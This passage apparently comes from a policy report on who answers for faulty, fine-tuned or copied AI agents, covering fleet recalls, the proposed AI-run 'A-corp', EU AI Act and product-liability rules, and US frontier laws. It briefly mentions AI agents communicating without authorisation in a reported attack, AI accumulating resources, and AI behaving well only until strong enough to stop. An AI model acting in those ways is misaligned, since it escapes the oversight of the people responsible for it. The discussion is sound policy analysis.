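Once the operator has found the faulty component, it has to deal with every agent that uses that component. All 600 agents run the base model, so if the fault is there, the operator should assume that every variant has it until tests show otherwise. One of the adapters may correct the fault, but the operator can't know this before testing. During the tests, the operator could require a person to approve all payments instead of shutting down the whole fleet.

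A false entry in one agent's notes affects only that agent, any forks made after the entry, and any agents that received the claim in a message or shared file. The operator can correct the entry, check those agents and leave the rest running. Stopping all 600 would interrupt everyone's work without making the others safer. This does not apply if the operator has already used the notes containing the false entry to train an adapter.

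Chan and colleagues' 2024 design allows for this difference, since an ID can link to incidents involving one instance, one user, a whole system or several versions of it. A fault in the base model belongs in the system's record, where anyone dealing with another instance can see it. But a fine-tuned model gets a new system identifier, so people dealing with that model will see a warning about the base model only if someone follows the links between the two.

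Investigators can find out who made an agent by following these links up to its parents, but a recall requires following them down to its descendants. An operator can list its own four adapters, but the developer of an openly published model has no list of everyone who has fine-tuned it. Hashes don't help if someone has merged an adapter into the base, because the merged file has a different hash. Bengio and colleagues describe research on hiding watermarks in a model's weights and on inferring whether one model was fine-tuned from another. Such methods could show that a suspect model descends from a faulty base, but only after someone has found the model.

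### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for tying an AI's action to a human principal, and compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers. Agent IDs with identity binding are one way to achieve it. Thick identity distinguishes the AI agents themselves, by finding lasting units with stable and coherent goals. It is meant to let the law penalise the AI that misbehaved in a way that changes what it does next.

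They doubt that anyone can find these units by inspection. Copies of one model may have different goals, and agents from different companies may share a goal. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners' names would be on record.

An A-corp acts through cryptographic keys. The agent with the main key can do anything the company may legally do and can issue limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent inspect network settings but not change them, and another might allow purchases of up to $100. Banks and suppliers check the token without needing to know how many agents are behind it. Anything an agent does with a valid token counts as the A-corp's own act, so the company can't escape liability by blaming a rogue subagent.

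### Whether shared resources sort agents into units

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop coherent goals without anyone designing them to. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and the A-corp holds both. The agent with the main key therefore has a reason to give broad powers only to agents whose goals it trusts. Suppose it is booking a flight to Istanbul, and a copy with a different prompt wants to book one to Copenhagen. It might let the copy research cars to the airport but not buy tickets. If it trusts the wrong agent, the two will spend the company's money on conflicting aims until the company can no longer pay for the computing power they run on. The surviving A-corps would be those whose agents work towards compatible goals. A court could then influence all of such a company's agents by fining it.

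This is an argument by analogy with human firms, and no A-corps exist to test it on. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. At most, the simulation supports the assumption that models respond to incentives. It does not show whether they would sort themselves into coherent groups.

The keyholder may also judge other agents poorly, as the models in Kundu and colleagues' tests did. Arbel and colleagues accept that keyholders will make mistakes, and they rely on bankruptcy to remove the worst keyholders. But an owner can keep a badly run A-corp in business by continuing to add money, and agents in different A-corps can work together without sharing any property. The agents on OpenAI's message board cooperated across hundreds of separate tasks.

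Bankruptcy also removes companies that lose money, which are not always the ones that do harm. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million in damage, and could remove the risk for $2,000 a year. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, so society benefits from the precaution. But the A-corp can lose only its $50,000, so its own expected loss is $500 a year and it saves money by doing nothing. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They respond to problems like this by arguing that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and that the law could remove the limit if necessary.

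They list three objections to their own idea: that it treats AI too much like a person, that an AI may behave well only until it is strong enough to stop, and that people may gradually lose power to AI-run companies. On the first, they argue that an agent need not be conscious to respond to incentives, since even bacteria change course when nearby nutrients change. That is a fair answer about consciousness, but the scheme also needs agents' goals to stay stable across prompts and copies, and it is much less certain that they do.

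The other two objections are harder to answer, because A-corps would give AI agents a legal way to accumulate money and computing power. Researchers usually treat an AI's tendency to acquire resources as a danger, but Arbel and colleagues treat it as a means of control, since a court could confiscate what an A-corp owns. The threat of confiscation works only while the agents would lose more from a penalty than they would gain from breaking the law, and while people can still enforce court judgments.

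### Whether human liability is enough

Many legal scholars think the law needs only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots cause benefits or injuries. Other scholars they cite argue that existing technical and commercial systems constrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with people and companies.

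Arbel and colleagues reply that the responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and that nobody can supervise every decision of an agent without losing the benefit of having one. They compare holding only that person liable to a legal system that can punish only the employer when a shop worker murders people. The employer may have had no warning, while the worker could have chosen not to commit the crime.

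The comparison is weaker for AI agents because an operator can retrain an agent's model, test a thousand copies of the agent before deploying one, and inspect everything it has read, none of which an employer can do with a worker. Liability can also influence decisions that don't require constant supervision, such as how many agents to run, what they may spend and how much insurance to buy. If the operator has to repay the $40,000 whether or not it was careless, it has a reason to limit payments even though it could not have foreseen this one.

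Human liability does little for the victim when nobody can find the owner or the owner can't pay. An A-corp with its own money would help, but so would compulsory insurance, which doesn't require a theory of what AI agents want. The case for thick identity is stronger if agents run for years, earn their own money and act in ways their owners can no longer correct. The operator of the 600 agents can still retrain an adapter, delete a note or withdraw permission to make payments. To recover the $40,000, the client only has to show that the payment came from this operator's fleet, not which of the four answers describes the agent that made it.

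## Who answers for a modified or copied agent

The client who lost $40,000 to a forged invoice can claim it from the operator of the 600 agents, and the operator may then want the money back from someone else. Suppose the operator bought its bookkeeping adapter from a small accounting-software firm, which trained the adapter on a third company's base model. All three companies made decisions that led to the payment. Their legal duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training, what the agent is for and whether a product was defective, and hardly at all on how many copies are running.

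### Which EU rules apply, and when

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for models and the systems built on them. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is the model's provider. The finished bookkeeping agent is an AI system, and the strictest rules for systems cover only high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. A separate law on product liability determines who compensates people harmed by a defective product.

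The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because the necessary technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

| EU rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| New product liability rules | 9 December 2026, for products new to the market |
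| High-risk systems, by use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### An adapter and the one-third line

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

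The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a firm that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

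An annex gives an approximate formula for the number of operations in training:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. One of the annex's examples is a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Suppose the accounting firm trains an adapter for it on 20,000 work records of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That makes 60 million tokens:

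- original model: 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²³
- one-third line: ≈ 1.2 × 10²³
- adapter: 6 × 1.7 billion × 60 million ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁷

The threshold is 200,000 times the adapter's training compute. The firm would have to train on 12 trillion tokens to reach it. The formula also overstates the adapter's compute, because training leaves the base weights unchanged. Yet Hahm and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on a similarly modest scale can weaken a model's safeguards.

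If the firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation went into training the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Training the adapter takes far less than either amount.

The Commission chose computation because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It made the threshold relative because the same training data requires more computation on a larger model. It accepts that few modifications reach the threshold now, but expects more will as companies spend more on them.

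Because the criterion is only indicative, the European Commission could still hold a firm responsible for a tiny adapter that removed a model's safeguards against helping to build weapons. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. A small firm could reasonably conclude that it has no duties as a model provider.

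Responsibility also depends on who trains the adapter. If the base developer does, the European Commission regards the adapted model as the same model, so the developer must include the adapter in its continuing risk assessment if the model poses systemic risk. If an outside firm trains an identical adapter, neither company has to test it under these rules unless the change is large enough to make the firm a provider. The developer may not know that the adapter exists. For fine-tuning through a developer's online service, the Commission would consider who controls the weights.

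### Changing a high-risk system

Under the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system, as does anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The accounting firm would have to assess and document the new system if it trained an adapter that turned an interview-scheduling agent into one that ranks applicants. The rule has no computation threshold, so this would apply however little training the adapter took.

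Once the high-risk rules apply, the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system. However, the European Union's 2026 regulation requires it to give the new provider technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help the system's provider will get. Developers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. Authorities can fine companies that fail to cooperate.

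The operator would usually be a deployer, a company that uses a system under its own authority. Deployers of high-risk systems have to monitor them, keep logs and report serious incidents. An operator that substantially changes the system also takes on the provider's duties.

Supervision also depends on whether the same corporate group develops both the model and the system. If so, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both. If the companies are unrelated, the Commission supervises the model and national authorities supervise the system, so neither has direct authority over everything that led to a failure.

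### Who pays for damage

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they were not careless. It replaces a directive from 1985, which still covers older products. Software counts as a product, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

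The directive would not help the client with the forged invoice, because it does not cover a company's lost payment. It compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damage to property that is not used solely for work, or loss of data that is not used for work. The client would have to rely on its contract with the operator or on national law about fault, which the directive leaves in place.

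Suppose a support agent can adjust customers' home heating. It sets a boiler too high, and the resulting fire destroys a woman's kitchen. If the operator assembled the agent for its own use, the operator is the manufacturer. The base developer and the firm that trained the support adapter may be liable as manufacturers of defective components. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the others under national law.

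She does not have to identify the faulty component herself. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose evidence such as their logs. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or its role in the damage is likely, and the court must then presume it. The companies can then try to prove otherwise.

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service becomes a manufacturer as well. Where product safety rules set no other test, the change has to meet two conditions:

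- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk

An adapter could meet both conditions with a tiny fraction of the training compute needed to reach the Commission's one-third threshold. According to DataGuidance, the same principles apply when a substantial modification comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period within which an injured person must normally bring a claim.

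The modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This rule is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but harder to apply to a model with an adapter. The firm that added the adapter could point out that the base model's file is unchanged, while the base developer could reply that the fault appears only when the adapter is switched on.

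The base developer's liability depends on control. If it authorises the modification, or can still supply updates, the product may remain within its control, in which case it can't avoid liability by showing that a later substantial modification caused the defect. A developer that approves each adapter on its own servers fits this description well. It is less clear whether a general licence to modify downloaded weights counts as authorisation.

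For the bookkeeping fleet, which is not a high-risk use, the main EU duties are:

| Duty | Base developer | Firm that trained the adapter | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | If the model poses systemic risk | None | None |
| Document | Yes, with some open-source exemptions | None | None |
| Report serious incidents | If the model poses systemic risk | None | None |
| Pay under product liability law | If the base is a defective component | If the adapter is a defective component | As manufacturer of an agent built for its own use |

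The last row applies only to the kinds of damage the directive covers. The operator and the adapter firm still have good reasons to test this fleet, such as contracts and the risk of lawsuits, but the AI Act does not require them to.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The total in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions as nearly identical.

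Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds reinforcement learning that takes 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the later training brings the model under the law. This law adds the two amounts together, whereas the EU's test for modifiers compares the new training with the old.

The law is less clear when another company does the later training. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Training an adapter on 60 million tokens for a base model with 70 billion weights takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one four-millionth of that threshold. The more natural reading is that the accounting firm is not a frontier developer, even if training the base model alone took more than 10²⁶ operations.

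A draft of Illinois Senate Bill 315 exempted the original developer from responsibility for derivative versions made by an unaffiliated person, and covered that person if they met the definition themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) removed both provisions, and the later definition does not include them. Their removal does not by itself make the original developer responsible for every adapter, but it leaves the developer without an express exemption.

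The operator is not a frontier developer either, because it runs the model without training it at that scale. The laws cover few companies so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models are above the threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws also cover a developer based elsewhere if people in one of these states can use its model.

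The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In Illinois, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). They must also publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, and pay for an independent audit every year. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a system, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

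These laws would not help the defrauded client. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois bill gives private individuals no right to sue. The client would again have to rely on contract or negligence law.

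### Why 600 copies count as one

None of these rules sets a threshold for the number of copies running at once. The computation thresholds count only training, so running more agents doesn't bring anyone closer to them. If the 600 agents each handle 20 tasks a day at 50,000 tokens per task, they process 600 million tokens a day. With a base model of 70 billion weights, this takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, more than three times what it took to train the adapter.

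The European Union's 2026 regulation comes closest to this question in a passage about high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules begin. A company that has lawfully released one unit of such a system can keep supplying other units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

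The regulation doesn't settle whether each running agent is a "unit". Its wording fits machines that leave a factory one at a time better than software that starts and stops within minutes. If each running agent is a unit, the operator could go from 50 applicant-ranking agents to 5,000 without new duties, while retraining one adapter might trigger the full set of duties.

Scale matters indirectly. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk partly because it has many users, and the American revenue threshold tends to cover companies whose models are widely used. But a business counts as one customer whether it runs six agents or 600.

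### Where responsibility should lie

A reform could place the main responsibility with the base developer, with the firm that modified the model or with the operator. Each of them can do something different about a failure:

| What went wrong | Base developer | Firm that trained the adapter | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the base | Repair it for everyone | Test for it, perhaps train around it | Stop or restrict its agents |
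| Fault in the adapter | Make safeguards harder to train away | Retrain the adapter | Switch the adapter off |
| Failure of the group | Test copies together, warn customers | Little, unless it sees the whole fleet | Change the number of agents, their connections and permissions |

The argument for holding the base developer responsible rests on the first row. Suppose a fault in the base causes an error in one of every 100,000 bookkeeping tasks, and each error costs $40,000. At 4.4 million tasks a year, the fleet's operator loses about $1.75 million. If a repair costs $5 million, this operator has little reason to pay for it alone. But a thousand similar operators together lose $1.75 billion, so a developer that has to bear those losses will make the repair.

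This argument doesn't extend easily to adapters. A developer that had to pay for faults in training it never saw would probably forbid fine-tuning or charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. It also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. But the developer still bears some blame if a few harmful examples are enough to remove its safeguards, because it chose how to build them.

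Making the modifier responsible works best for a fault in the adapter, because the accounting firm chose the training data and one round of tests would protect every customer that uses the adapter. The EU's rule on high-risk systems follows this approach and requires the original provider to share what it knows. The approach works much less well for a fault in the base, because a small firm would have to answer for something it can't repair and might not be able to pay for. The EU's product liability law partly addresses this by excusing modifiers for parts that their changes did not affect.

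The operator has the most control over group failures. Contract-drafting agents might rely on a false note in their shared file, but the operator decided that they would share the file, how many would read it and what they could do without approval. A court applying the European Union's 2024 directive can consider how a product foreseeably interacts with other products. It is unclear whether 50 copies are separate products that affect one another or parts of a single product, but either view points to the company that connected them.

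The operator may still have had no way of knowing how the model behaves in groups. The Hugging Face attack raised no question of how to divide responsibility, because OpenAI had developed the model, trained it further and run the agents. If a customer had run them, making only the customer responsible would have left OpenAI with little reason to change the training that had reinforced unauthorised communication.

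None of the three positions handles all three failures well, but a reform need not make one company responsible for everything. The operator can pay compensation first, because the victim can usually identify it, and then recover the money from whoever caused the fault. To do so, the operator needs records that trace the fault to a component and contracts that preserve its right to recover. Whoever makes a change can be responsible for testing it. Testing duties could depend on how much the change affects behaviour, for instance whether a model refuses fewer harmful requests with an adapter than without it. Such a rule would catch small but dangerous adapters that a computation threshold misses, but every modifier would have to run at least a short test to find out whether the rule applied.

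A rule for groups would also need a threshold, and the number of copies is a poor choice. An operator could stay under that threshold by dividing the fleet between subsidiaries or by giving longer jobs to fewer agents. A single agent that can spend $1 million without approval also puts far more money at risk than six hundred agents that can each spend $100. Regulators could instead base the threshold on what all of an operator's connected agents can do together without a person's approval, such as how much money they can move or how many customers' records they can change.
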